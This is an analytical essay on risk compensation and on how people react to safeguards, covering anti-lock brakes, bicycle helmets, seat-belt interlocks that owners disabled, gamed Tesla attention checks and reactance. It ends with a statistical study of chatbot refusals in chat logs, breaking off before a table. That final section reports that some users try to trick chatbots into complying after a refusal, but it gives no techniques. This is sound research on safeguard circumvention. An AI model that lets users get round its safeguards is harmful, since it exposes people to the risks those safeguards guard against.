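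German insurers found that cars with ABS crashed more often than similar cars without it, possibly because riskier drivers had chosen the system. But differences between buyers can't explain much of the American increase, since Kahane compared the same models before and after ABS became standard. Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, made a similar comparison of seven General Motors models that had no ABS in 1991 and had it as standard in 1992. Rollovers rose by 39% relative to other crashes, with a standard error of 16 percentage points.

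Compensation is harder to rule out, although the early pattern of deaths with ABS was the opposite of the one Peltzman had reported. Vrolix cites a 1997 study by Farmer and colleagues in which cars with ABS had fewer crashes that killed other road users, but 24% more that killed their own occupants. If drivers had become generally more reckless, they should have hit more pedestrians. But the better brakes might have prevented enough of those collisions to hide some extra recklessness.

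Evans's data on rear-end crashes also give only weak support to compensation. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car in front, but 30% more likely to have another car run into them. The second figure could arise even if drivers with ABS were no more reckless, because the car behind may not be able to stop as quickly. On dry roads, cars with ABS were 23% more likely to run into a moving car in front, which would fit the short gaps in Oslo. But that estimate had a standard error of 15 points, so the increase could well be due to chance.

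To test for compensation directly, Mazzae and colleagues measured the speeds of 7,464 vehicles from bridges over four Ohio highways and used their licence plates to look up which ones had ABS. They measured each vehicle as it drove away, so that drivers wouldn't notice and slow down. When they allowed for the car's age, the site and whether the road was wet, ABS made no detectable difference to speed. Before those adjustments, vehicles with ABS averaged 69.9 miles an hour and the rest averaged 69.5, a bigger gap than one would usually expect from chance in a sample that large. The cars' age could explain that gap, because people drove newer cars faster and newer cars were presumably more likely to have ABS.

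One table in their report shows statistically significant differences between the two kinds of brake among vehicles doing at least 66 to 69 miles an hour, although they write that there were none. The table seems to take account of the road surface but not the car's age, so age could explain these differences too. Even if ABS caused the whole 0.4 mile-an-hour difference, it would add only about 1% to a car's kinetic energy, far too little to explain a 28% rise in fatal run-off-road crashes.

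The study provides less evidence about other kinds of risk. Mazzae and colleagues didn't measure following distance, the behaviour that differed in Oslo, and they collected data only in daylight on divided highways. Drivers with ABS could still have taken bends faster on country roads. In a second study, NHTSA lent people instrumented cars for two months, with ABS in one month and ordinary brakes in the other. The type of brake had no significant effect on any measure of their driving. Together, these studies make it unlikely that average American drivers compensated much, but a reckless minority could have gone undetected.

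### Did drivers misuse the brakes?

Drivers used to learn to pump the brake pedal on slippery roads. Pumping can defeat ABS, and Kahane's report warned drivers not to do it. ABS can also make a noise and shake the pedal, which may startle drivers into letting go. In one of the first accidents involving ABS, according to Issues in Science and Technology, a police officer in a high-speed chase felt the unfamiliar vibration and took his foot off the brake.

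Steering is another possible cause. A driver who panics may brake hard and jerk the steering wheel to one side. In an older car whose front wheels have locked, this has almost no effect, but a car with ABS still goes where the driver steers, which may be off the road. This would explain why ABS did well in collisions with other vehicles and badly in crashes with trees. But when Mazzae's team and others tested drivers on a track and in a simulator, many steered too much but few left the road, so steering may account for only a small part of the increase.

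Many drivers knew little about anti-lock brakes. In a national telephone survey by NHTSA, 18% of drivers didn't know whether their car had ABS, and 65% of those who drove cars with ABS had received no instruction about its benefits before using it. Mazzae and colleagues reasonably asked how drivers could be adapting to something that many of them knew so little about. But the survey also found some overconfidence. For example, some drivers thought ABS let them follow other cars more closely, even though it hardly shortens stopping distances on dry roads.

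Broughton and Baughan (2000), in *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, tested whether knowing about ABS affected drivers' accident rates. They sent questionnaires to 80,000 British car owners, and about 21,000 replied, reporting 1,684 accidents. Drivers of cars with ABS reported about 10% fewer accidents. Adjusting for age, sex, mileage and other factors reduced the difference to 3%, with a margin of error from 12% fewer accidents to 7% more. Among drivers with ABS, those who knew more about it had fewer accidents. If overreliance on the brakes had been the main problem, one might have expected the best-informed drivers to do worse.

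But drivers' knowledge of ABS didn't explain all the differences in accidents. Men up to 55 had about 16% fewer accidents with ABS, while women had about 18% more and older men about 10% more, though neither increase was statistically significant. Even the older men who knew most about ABS tended to report more accidents than older men without it. Broughton and Baughan suggested that younger men might press the pedal harder or spot emergencies sooner. People who know about brakes may also be more careful in general, so teaching everyone else about ABS might not help as much as you would expect from the survey.

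### How experience changes the response

The American anomaly weakened in later data. In 1995, Hertz and colleagues had found 60% more fatal rollovers with ABS and 91% more fatal side impacts with fixed objects. By 2000, according to Mazzae and colleagues, Hertz's team had found fewer run-off-road crashes and rollovers with ABS across crashes of all severities. Among fatal crashes, the only remaining statistically significant increase was in rollovers of light trucks and vans. Because fatal crashes of any one type are rare, the analysis could have missed a smaller increase among cars.

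Misuse would fade in this way as drivers learned to keep their foot on the brake. Compensation would probably grow, because drivers have to discover what their brakes can do before they can take advantage of them. In a test-track experiment by Smiley and Rochford, 20 drivers who heard an explanation of ABS and then practised emergency stops for half an hour went on to drive faster than people with ordinary brakes. Another 20 who heard the explanation but didn't practise did not drive significantly faster. The fading is therefore evidence for misuse, but it isn't conclusive, because manufacturers were also improving ABS and the 2000 study looked at newer cars.

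National death rates couldn't have separated these explanations. If deaths stay level while ABS spreads, the brakes may be useless, drivers may be misusing them or taking more risks, or traffic may have grown. The Munich researchers assigned ABS to drivers at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other respects, and differences in their driving were probably due to the brakes. Pumping the pedal and cornering too fast can each cancel the benefit of ABS, and the researchers could tell the two apart only because they also recorded how people drove.

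The length of a trial also matters, because a short one may end while drivers are still misusing a device and before they have learned to rely on it. NHTSA's study gave drivers one month with ABS, which may have been too short for people who seldom brake hard. Munich's taxi drivers had far more practice, including on snow and ice, where they became less cautious than the brakes justified.

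## Do helmets make people take more risks?

Cyclists who aren't used to helmets don't seem to ride faster when they wear one. Regular wearers ride more slowly without theirs, so a helmet may affect how people ride once they rely on it. Opponents of compulsory helmets argue that drivers pass closer to cyclists who wear them, and that helmet laws put people off cycling. Either effect could reduce the benefit of helmets even if wearers rode as before.

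Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, reviewed 23 studies of whether helmet wearers take more risks. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In ten of the studies, cyclists with helmets behaved more safely than cyclists without them.

This count makes the case against compensation look stronger than it is. Only three of the studies measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet, and four didn't look at cycling. One of those four surveyed schoolchildren and found that those who didn't wear bicycle helmets scored 31.5% higher on a scale of drinking, smoking, truancy and bullying. The survey compared different groups of children, so it doesn't show whether wearing a helmet changes how a child rides. The two studies that support compensation are also indirect. Both came from the same laboratory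 at the University of Bath, and one measured how drivers treated a cyclist while the other measured how people played a computer game.

### Who chooses to wear a helmet?

People usually decide for themselves whether to wear a helmet, so existing differences between wearers and non-wearers can look like risk compensation or hide it. Suppose 4% of 1,000 fast cyclists and 2% of 1,000 slow cyclists crash each year, and helmets don't change how anyone rides. If 70% of the fast cyclists and 30% of the slow ones wear helmets, 3.4% of wearers crash but only 2.6% of non-wearers, so helmets seem to make people reckless. If instead 30% of the fast cyclists and 70% of the slow ones wear helmets, the two crash rates swap. Even if helmets then made every wearer 20% more likely to crash, wearers would still crash less often (3.1%) than non-wearers (3.4%).

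Data on real cyclists link helmets to less of some risky behaviour and more of other kinds. In German crash data that Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed, cyclists without helmets were more than twice as likely to be drunk as those with them. In New South Wales, injured cyclists without helmets were more likely to have been drinking or to have disobeyed traffic controls, but those with helmets were more likely to have been riding on fast roads. The state already required helmets, so every cyclist without one was breaking the law.

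Esmaeilikia and colleagues infer from the safer behaviour of helmet wearers that helmets probably protect people better than crash studies have estimated. But those studies could easily have overestimated the protection instead. If careful riders tend to wear helmets and have gentler crashes, some of the benefit of careful riding will look like an effect of helmets when researchers compare head injuries among people who crashed.

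A trial in Bordeaux shows how selection can re-enter an experiment. Messiah and colleagues (2012), in *Risk Compensation: A Male Phenomenon?*, recruited 1,798 people who were borrowing bicycles and randomly gave them a free helmet, a brochure about helmets, both or neither. They then measured the speeds of 587 of these cyclists on video. Men with helmets averaged 19.2 kilometres an hour and men without them 16.8, while women rode at about the same speed either way. The researchers concluded that men compensate moderately.

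However, the researchers had randomised only who received a helmet, and riders chose whether to wear it. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, pointed out that helmets appeared in only 3.8% of the recordings, on no more than 39 people. These people may have been fast riders anyway, or they may have worn helmets for long, fast weekend rides but not when riding slowly to work to avoid arriving sweaty. Comparing the randomised groups would have avoided this problem, but so few people wore the free helmets that, even if each helmet had added 2.4 kilometres an hour, the average speed of the groups that received them would have risen by less than 0.2. Radun and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 publications citing the study had treated it as evidence of compensation, and admitted that two of their own team had once done the same.

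Schleinitz, Petzoldt and Gehlert (2018), in *Risk compensation?*, filmed 76 German cyclists for four weeks. Trips with a helmet averaged 4.5 kilometres, compared with 2.7 for trips without one. After adjusting for trip length, age, sex and type of bicycle, they found no significant association between helmet use and speed. They suggest that expecting to ride fast leads people to put on a helmet.

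Optional AI safeguards raise the same difficulty, because users who leave a safeguard on may be more careful than those who switch it off, or may be using the product for something more dangerous.

### The same cyclists with and without a helmet

In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had 35 volunteers in Oslo ride 400 metres downhill once with a helmet and once without, so that differences between people wouldn't affect the comparison. Regular helmet wearers rode more slowly and felt more at risk without their helmets. Cyclists who weren't used to helmets rode at the same speed either way and felt no safer with one on. Fyhri and Phillips later found the same pattern when 27 people rode with one hand on the handlebars, which was meant to make any difference larger.

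Researchers disagree about what the regular wearers' response means. Phillips and colleagues thought it was consistent with compensation and gave some support to people who urge caution about helmet laws. Esmaeilikia and colleagues counted it as not supporting compensation, which they define as happening only when someone who doesn't usually wear a helmet puts one on and takes more risk. They argue that slowing down without a helmet doesn't prove that people speed up when they put one on.

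The logic is right, but the definition seems too narrow. If regular wearers ride faster than they would without helmets, they are trading some of their protection for speed, no matter when they started doing so. The better objection is that they may have slowed down because they felt uneasy without something they always wear, and would have returned to their usual speed after a few rides.

People might also start to compensate only once they are used to a helmet. Fyhri and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation theory and bicycle helmets*, tested this with 31 cyclists who didn't normally wear one. The cyclists rode 2.4 kilometres downhill with and without a helmet, spent about two hours getting used to helmets on another route, and then repeated the descents. On the repeat descents, their speeds with and without a helmet differed by only 0.3 kilometres an hour. Given the margin of error,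 the true difference could be as large as 1.5 kilometres an hour, which is still well below the gap between the men in Bordeaux.

Two hours isn't long to form a habit. Weber, Sundfør and Fyhri (2017) designed a better test, in which half of 40 non-wearers would wear a helmet on every trip for three weeks while a phone app recorded their speed. Their abstract gives no results.

### A helmet worn indoors

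In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) tested whether protective equipment makes people bolder even when it can't protect them. They told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study, and randomly assigned each to wear the supposed eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money. They could bank the money at any time, but lost it if the balloon burst, which could happen on any press up to the 128th.

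On balloons that didn't burst, people in helmets pressed the button an average of 40 times and people in caps 31 times. Those in helmets also scored higher on a questionnaire about their appetite for thrills. Hedlund's conditions would predict no effect here, because the participants had no reason to think of the helmet as protection. Gamble and Walker suggested that the helmet unconsciously reminded people of safety and made them less cautious in general. If so, a safeguard against one danger could make people careless about others. But the helmet group's riskier play wasn't necessarily careless, and it was probably more profitable, because stopping after 64 presses would earn the most on average.

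Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, objected that the experimenters knew the study's purpose and spent some time adjusting the headgear, so they could have conveyed their expectations to the participants. If the participants were Bath students, they may also have known about Walker's well-publicised helmet research.

In *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control* (2019), Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues tried a partial replication with 40 people in Germany. They repeatedly chose between a gamble that paid either 11 cents or nothing and a safer one with the same average payout. The helmet group didn't take more risks in general or score higher on the thrills questionnaire. But when the alternative was the safest on offer, paying 5 or 6 cents, they chose the risky gamble 49% of the time, compared with 26% for people without helmets. The helmet group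 also had weaker brain activity of a kind associated with cognitive control, although this didn't predict how often someone chose the risky gamble.

This result doesn't refute Gamble and Walker's, because the game was different and an experiment with 20 people in each group would miss an effect as large as theirs more than half the time. But their finding is too weak to base a policy on, since it comes from one small experiment whose experimenters knew what they hoped to see.

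### Do drivers pass closer?

The other supporting study from Bath, *Drivers overtaking bicyclists* (Walker, 2007), looked at drivers. Walker rode around Salisbury and Bristol with hidden sensors that measured how much room overtaking vehicles left. Across 2,355 passes, vehicles came an average of 8.5 centimetres closer when he wore a helmet. Drivers left more space when he wore a long wig and looked like a woman from behind. Walker thought drivers might see less risk in passing a cyclist with a helmet. If so, they were compensating for someone else's protection, and the cyclist would bear most of the added risk.

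Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalysed Walker's data. When they allowed for vehicle size, the city and Walker's distance from the kerb, the difference in passing distance fell to 5.8 centimetres. Passes within a metre made up 5.2% of the total with a helmet and 4.1% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. They also objected that Walker's sample was too large. This is a poor objection, because a large sample makes small effects easier to detect but doesn't create them.

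Walker and Robinson (2018), in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers*, replied that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards information and leaves too little statistical power. They added that a slightly different cut-off would reverse the conclusion, and Olivier and Walter's own figures show a significant association with a cut-off of 1.5 metres. Both sides find that drivers passed slightly closer when Walker wore a helmet, but they disagree about whether the difference matters. It isn't clear that a shift of six centimetres, mostly among vehicles more than a metre away, causes any collisions. Radun and Lajunen also object that Walker knew when he was wearing the helmet, and could unconsciously have moved his head in ways that made drivers give him more room when he rode without it.

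Closer passing would have to cause many more crashes to cancel the benefit of a helmet. *Investigating Helmet Promotion for Cyclists* cites a review of five studies which concluded that helmets reduce head and brain injuries by 63 to 88%. At the lower figure, crashes would have to rise by 170% before head injuries returned to their previous level. Even if selection has inflated the estimate and the true reduction is 40%, crashes would have to rise by two thirds. But helmets don't protect arms and legs, so any increase in crashes would increase those injuries.

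### Do helmet laws reduce cycling?

Someone who dislikes helmets can also respond to a helmet law by driving or taking the bus instead. This displacement is itself harmful if people lose the exercise. A University of New South Wales review, summarised in DriveSmartBC's *Bicycle Helmet Use*, found two studies that supported the claim that helmet laws reduce cycling, eight with mixed results and 13 that didn't support it. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of meta-analyses, concludes that cycling may fall after a law but doesn't necessarily stay down, and that other factors matter much more to whether people cycle.

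Researchers also dispute whether repealing a helmet law would increase cycling. Rissel and Wen concluded from a survey in Sydney that repeal would greatly increase it there. In *Response to Rissel and Wen*, Olivier, Churches and colleagues (2012) accused them of several errors in interpreting their statistics. In any case, what people say they would do if the law changed is weak evidence of what they would do.

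A drop in cycling can make a helmet law look more effective than it is. Suppose that helmets halve the risk of head injury and that a law raises helmet use from 25% to 77%. If people cycle as much and as carefully as before, head injuries should fall by about 30%. If they also cycle 10% less, head injuries should fall by about 37%, and anyone counting hospital admissions might attribute the whole reduction to helmets.

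The opposite mistake is also possible. If a helmet law leads slow, occasional cyclists to give up cycling, the remaining cyclists will crash more often on average, even though none of them has become more reckless. According to Esmaeilikia and colleagues, Fyhri and others concluded from a 2008 survey of Norwegian bicycle owners that such a shift was more likely than risk compensation to explain the disappointing results of helmet laws.

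### People who have to wear one

Cyclists who wear a helmet only because the law requires it are the closest parallel to AI users with a safeguard they dislike. Esmaeilikia and colleagues cite a survey by Lajunen in which the main barriers to wearing a helmet were about comfort, such as heat, cold and hairstyles, and the perceived risk of a crash made no difference. Such cyclists might find a compulsory helmet annoying but not feel much safer, so they would have little reason to ride more dangerously.

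Very little research covers people who are required to wear helmets. The three Oslo experiments had 93 participants in total, some of whom wore helmets anyway, and wearing a helmet for an afternoon's research is not much like having to wear one every day. Schleinitz and colleagues excluded ten riders of fast electric bicycles because German law required them to wear helmets, which made their motives different. Radun and colleagues called for more rigorous studies that include people legally required to wear helmets.

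The most direct evidence is a 1991 technical report by a different Walker, whose observers watched cyclists in New South Wales before and after the state's helmet law. Helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77% within a year, so most helmet wearers in the second survey had probably started recently. Cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the law. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left the report out of their count because it wasn't peer-reviewed, although it comes closer to testing compulsory helmets than most of the studies they included.

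If the new wearers had become much more reckless, more cyclists should have been breaking the rules. But the survey could have missed an increase in speed, and some of the riskiest cyclists may have stopped cycling when the law came in. Nearly a quarter of adult cyclists kept riding without a helmet.

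## What do people do when they dislike a safeguard?

People who dislike a safeguard often disable it or do as little as they can to satisfy it, even if they don't want more risk. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of seat belt technology for the US Congress, describes surveys of drivers who wore seat belts only some of the time. Many said they would want to be wearing one in a crash. Their reasons for not wearing one included short trips, haste, forgetfulness and discomfort.

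Someone who leaves their seat belt off loses all of its protection, even if they drive exactly as before. Belts cut the risk of death by about 45%, so a belted driver who compensates would have to take about 80% more risk to be as likely to die.

### The seat belt interlock

In the early 1970s, American cars had seat belts, but only 12 to 15% of people wore them. NHTSA let carmakers choose between automatic protection, such as airbags, and a light and buzzer that came on for at least a minute if someone in a front seat was unbelted. Most carmakers chose the light and buzzer. Drivers silenced the buzzer by buckling the belt behind them or tying a knot in it.

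The agency responded with the ignition interlock, which it required from August 1973 in new cars without automatic protection. The engine wouldn't start until the driver had sat down and then pulled out or fastened the belt, so drivers could no longer get round the safeguard by leaving the belt permanently buckled. The system also covered front passengers, but a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could trigger it.

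NHTSA seems to have funded only one trial of seat-belt interlocks beforehand, in rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in cars without any reminder, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and light, and 56% in cars that also had an interlock. But a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. An earlier study of privately owned cars had found no significant effect from the buzzer. People have little reason to tamper with a car they are about to return, so the rental trial probably overestimated the buzzer's effect in cars people owned. Trials of other safeguards could also overestimate their effect if participants have little reason to remove them.

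The interlock raised belt use at first. Robertson reported in 1975 that 59% of drivers in 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with buzzers. A later NHTSA survey of 19 cities put the figures at 67% and 28%. Even so, at least a third of drivers were unbelted in cars designed not to start unless the driver's belt was fastened. Some had presumably unbuckled after starting the engine and put up with the warning sound. According to the Transportation Research Board, the gain shrank as more owners disconnected the interlock or found a way round it.

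Some people paid for help getting round a safeguard. In early 1974 a mail-order company in North Carolina offered new car owners an override device for $4.98. In its sales letter, the company complained about having to buckle up a briefcase or a bowling ball and appealed to anyone who thought that they, "instead of Congress", should decide whether to wear a belt. A recipient protested to his congressman, who asked NHTSA about it. Replying for the agency in *FMVSS Interpretation*, Schneider (1974) called such sales "reprehensible" but explained that the agency's authority over a car ended once its first owner had bought it.

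Other owners complained to their representatives. In October 1974, little more than a year after the rule took effect, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or buzzers lasting more than eight seconds. Some opponents didn't object to belts themselves. According to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*, carmakers had only about six months' notice to install the system, and it could annoy even drivers who buckled up.

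Owners who disconnected the interlock lost only their own protection, but the political backlash also harmed people who would have accepted a milder safeguard. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a light and chime lasting four to eight seconds, then tested this reminder on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport. Of the drivers with the reminder, 13.1% wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of those without one. In 2004, the agency still could not require anything stronger than this ineffective reminder.

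### How belt use recovered

Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to 75% in 2002, which the Transportation Research Board attributes largely to state laws and well-publicised enforcement. By 2025 it had reached 91.3%, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). Carmakers also began to fit stronger reminders voluntarily, including one from Ford that chimed and flashed intermittently for up to five minutes. In a study in Oklahoma, 76% of drivers with this reminder wore belts, compared with 71% in other late-model Fords. If the reminder caused the difference, it led about one in six drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted to buckle up. The interlock had increased belt use much more, but Congress ended it after a year.

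Belt laws are coercive too, and many Americans disliked the idea of them. In a 1978 survey, people preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over measures that would force them to buckle up, whether by interlock or by law. Perhaps the laws lasted because they rarely interrupt anyone. Drivers notice them mainly when stopped by the police, whereas the interlock made people buckle up even to move the car a few feet up the drive. But belts had also become more comfortable by the time the laws passed, and more people believed in them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

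### Attention checks in partly automated cars

Drivers today have found a way to live with a safeguard without switching it off. Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people who had never used such a system as they drove a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The car judged their attention by whether it detected a slight turning force on the steering wheel. If it didn't, it displayed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds. Eventually it slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

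The drivers set off 3,858 alerts in 12,161 miles. As they learned how much inattention the system allowed, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26% between the first week and the fourth, but the rate of alerts that went on to later stages fell by 64%. In video recorded around first-stage alerts, the share of time that drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and they looked away from the road more. When an alert began, they put their hands back on the wheel about as quickly as before, but they took them off about a second sooner after it ended.

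The check was also a poor measure of attention. About half of the first-stage alerts came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel, as did eight of the nine lockouts in which the researchers could see the driver's hands. That could easily teach drivers to treat an alert as a chore rather than a warning. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, although a single driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The system locked out four drivers in all, and three of them tried to turn it back on, two within two seconds.

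The Tesla study had no comparison group without alerts, so the drivers may have become less attentive because they trusted the steering more, which would be risk compensation. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes a similar study of 29 people in Volvos. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the assistance system on than when they drove unaided, and two of the three groups became more distracted as the month went on. The Tesla drivers could well have been both relying on the automation and doing just enough to stop the alerts from escalating.

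Drivers accept some forms of monitoring. Cox, Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of cars that use a camera to check whether the driver is distracted or drowsy, and 87% said they had the system on for most or all of their trips. This figure is self-reported, but evidence on such systems will soon be plentiful because the European Union now requires distraction warnings in all new cars (Shu, 2026, *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars*).

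### Reactance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. According to the theory, when someone threatens or takes away a freedom that people believe they have, such as deciding whether to wear a seat belt, they feel an urge to restore it. The urge is stronger if the freedom matters to them and the threat is severe. They may do the forbidden thing, do something similar, or get angry with whoever made the rule. The forbidden option may also become more attractive to them.

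This last effect could make reactance more damaging than ordinary circumvention, because a ban that makes people want something they had ignored can cause harm that wouldn't otherwise have occurred.

James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested the theory on actual behaviour in *American Graffiti* (1976). They put signs in university toilet cubicles asking people not to write on the walls. The signs were either polite or stern, and carried the name of either a police security chief or someone on the grounds committee. People wrote the most graffiti on the stern signs from the security chief. Obeying a stern sign takes no more effort than obeying a polite one, so effort can't explain the difference. However, the experiment doesn't show that the stern signs led to more graffiti than there would have been with no signs.

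Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, studied reactance to chatbots. They asked 158 Americans to imagine a situation such as having high blood pressure and planning a fast-food dinner. Each participant told a chatbot about the plan, and the chatbot advised against it. It was blunt with one group and polite with another. With a third, it pretended to misspeak, starting to criticise the plan and then correcting itself.

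On a seven-point scale, people who got blunt advice rated the threat to their freedom at an average of 2.75, against 2.00 for polite advice. They were also angrier (2.45 against 1.73) and found the message less persuasive (2.62 against 3.44). The feigned slips seemed about as threatening as blunt advice, but more surprising and funnier. The differences are clear, but even the blunt chatbot scored well below the midpoint for threat and anger. The researchers had also given participants the dinner plan they were defending, and the chatbot couldn't stop them from following it. We therefore can't infer from the experiment how often people would get round a chatbot that refused a request they cared about.

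Other experiments that Cox and colleagues review suggest that tone affects feelings more reliably than behaviour. In one, softer wording made refusing a friend's request seem more polite, but didn't necessarily stop people from asking again. In another, a rude exercise robot made people feel more competitive and work harder. Reminding people that they have a choice may have more effect. Carpenter and Pascual found that requests seemed less threatening and won more compliance when followed by a reminder, such as "but you are free", that people could refuse.

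### Effort and the compliance budget

Research on workplace computer security offers a less emotional explanation. In *Users Are Not the Enemy*, published in 1999, Anne Adams and Martina Angela Sasse used a questionnaire and interviews to find out why employees broke password rules. Employees had to remember several passwords and change them often, so they wrote them down or chose ones that were easy to guess. Security departments also told them little about the threats, so they had little idea what the rules were for. Adams and Sasse concluded that the rules clashed with the employees' work, and that carelessness alone didn't explain their behavior.

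Adam Beautement, Sasse and Mike Wonham developed this into a theory of the "compliance budget" in 2008, after interviewing 17 employees of two large companies. Employees weigh the burden of a rule against the benefit they see in it, for themselves and for the company. They will put up with a limited amount of effort that mainly benefits their employer. Each rule uses up part of this budget, and once the budget is gone, employees start to cut corners.

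In a simple version, rule i comes up nᵢ times a day and takes tᵢ seconds each time. The daily burden is the sum of nᵢtᵢ over all the rules, and people stop complying when it exceeds their budget B. Suppose employees will tolerate eight minutes a day, and a login takes 15 seconds and comes up 40 times. That adds up to ten minutes, so they look for a way round it. Halving the number of logins would cut the burden to five minutes, while wording the request more politely wouldn't change it. Whether people follow a rule also depends on the other rules. If the login already takes seven minutes a day, people may ignore a sensible new check that takes two.

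The evidence for this theory comes mostly from what people say about their own rule-breaking. An employee who broke a rule because he resents being told what to do may well tell an interviewer that he was busy. Interviews could therefore make effort look more important than it is.

### Which explanation fits better?

If reactance is the main problem, changing a safeguard's tone or giving people a choice should reduce resistance, even if the safeguard takes just as long. Interrupting people less often and delaying them less should help more if the main problem is effort.

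Cars allow a rough comparison, because researchers can check which safety features drivers have switched off. IIHS's *lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* cites a study of Hondas that owners had brought in for service. Only a third of the cars had lane departure warning on, but all except one had forward collision warning on, although owners were equally free to use either system. Lane warnings probably sounded much more often in ordinary driving, which favours the effort explanation, though drivers may also have thought them less useful.

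IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. Between the studies, more carmakers replaced sounds with vibrations and moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu. The effort explanation predicts that people will leave a system on if it is harder to turn off, while reactance, if anything, predicts the opposite. But the cars and their owners also differed between the two studies, and drivers may have come to value the systems more.

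The same research found that drivers had speeding alerts on in 71% of vehicles with visual-only alerts, but in 14% of those with audible ones. Both theories can explain that gap, because a beep is harder to ignore than a light and also feels more like a telling-off.

Some people don't wear seat belts because of the effort, and others because they object on principle. In a survey that the Transportation Research Board cites, about a fifth of drivers wore belts only part of the time, mostly because of the effort or because they forgot. Another 4% rarely or never wore them. These drivers also mentioned discomfort, but some resented authority or felt that belts infringed their freedom. Effort therefore probably explains most of the resistance, although the few who object on principle may matter disproportionately. Drivers who don't wear belts have more crashes, traffic violations and arrests.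 When about a quarter of people in front seats were unbelted, around 60% of drivers in severe crashes were.

A reminder can help people who forget to wear a seat belt, but the small group who refuse would probably need something more forceful, and they are also the most hostile to it. In interviews for the 2004 review, 71% of this group rejected an interlock that would stop an unbelted driver from putting the car in gear. The review recommended developing interlocks for particular groups, such as people with drink-driving convictions, and better reminders for everyone else.

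## What do users do after a chatbot refuses?

After a refusal, many users end a conversation they would otherwise have continued. Most of those who carry on ask for the same thing again, and about one in five tries to trick the chatbot into complying. This evidence comes mainly from logs of conversations with models in use between 2023 and 2025.

After a refusal, users may get annoyed, leave, or try to get round the safeguard, and these reactions are easy to confuse. If a user is annoyed by a refusal but accepts it, the safeguard has worked. A user who leaves may have given up on the request, opened another chatbot, or started a new chat with the same one. Surveys and votes measure something close to annoyance, while logs record who stopped replying and what the others wrote next.

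### A natural experiment in chat logs

People who get a refusal tend to have asked for different things from people who get an answer, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Someone who types an obscene request to see what happens may leave whatever the reply. With Koala-13b, an early open-weight chatbot, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but adjusting for what they had asked shrank the gap to 3 points.

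A company could solve this problem by refusing at random, but it would have to answer some risky requests on purpose. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing logs instead. A chatbot's wording depends partly on chance, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and fulfil it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo contain an identically worded request for an episode of a series based on the film *Encanto*, in which the heroine hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once.

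Kireyev analysed English conversations from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a research site where people could try different models, and WildChat comes from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their logs. The analysis included only conversations in which OpenAI's moderation software gave the first message at least a slight risk score. Kireyev used an AI model to classify whether the first reply was a refusal, and measured whether the user then sent another message.

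Kireyev turned each opening message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then paired refused messages with answered ones that had very similar embeddings and close risk scores. This method discards a lot of data. For Vicuna-13b, another open-weight chatbot, 537 refusals produced only 61 pairs.

The main estimates therefore use every conversation. One statistical model predicts m, the chance that the user would continue after an answer, and another predicts e, the chance of a refusal. Let Y be 1 if the user continued and 0 if not. The effect of refusals is then

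(average of Y − m over refused conversations) − (weighted average of Y − m over answered ones),

where each answered conversation has a weight of e/(1 − e), so that those most likely to have ended in a refusal count most. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 29% and the user left, which contributes −0.29 to the first average. In the conversation where GPT-4 Turbo complied, m was 37%, but the user left anyway. This suggests that the predictions for such requests were too high, so the second average corrects the estimate towards zero.

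The method assumes that, among messages with similar content and risk scores, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. That is plausible for exact duplicates, where whether the chatbot refuses is mostly luck, but less certain for messages that are only similar. For example, a jailbreak phrase that the embedding misses could trigger a refusal and also indicate a determined user. Kireyev calculated that, in four of the seven cases with a clear effect, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain the result away, at least under one way of matching the messages.

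### How many people stopped?

Kireyev got reasonably precise estimates for 13 cases, each combining one model with one set of conversations. In seven cases, refusals made people less likely to send another message, by about 3 to 17 percentage points. Refusals had no distinguishable effect in the other six.

The table shows the seven clear cases. Its second and third columns follow from Kireyev's analysis of labelling errors.

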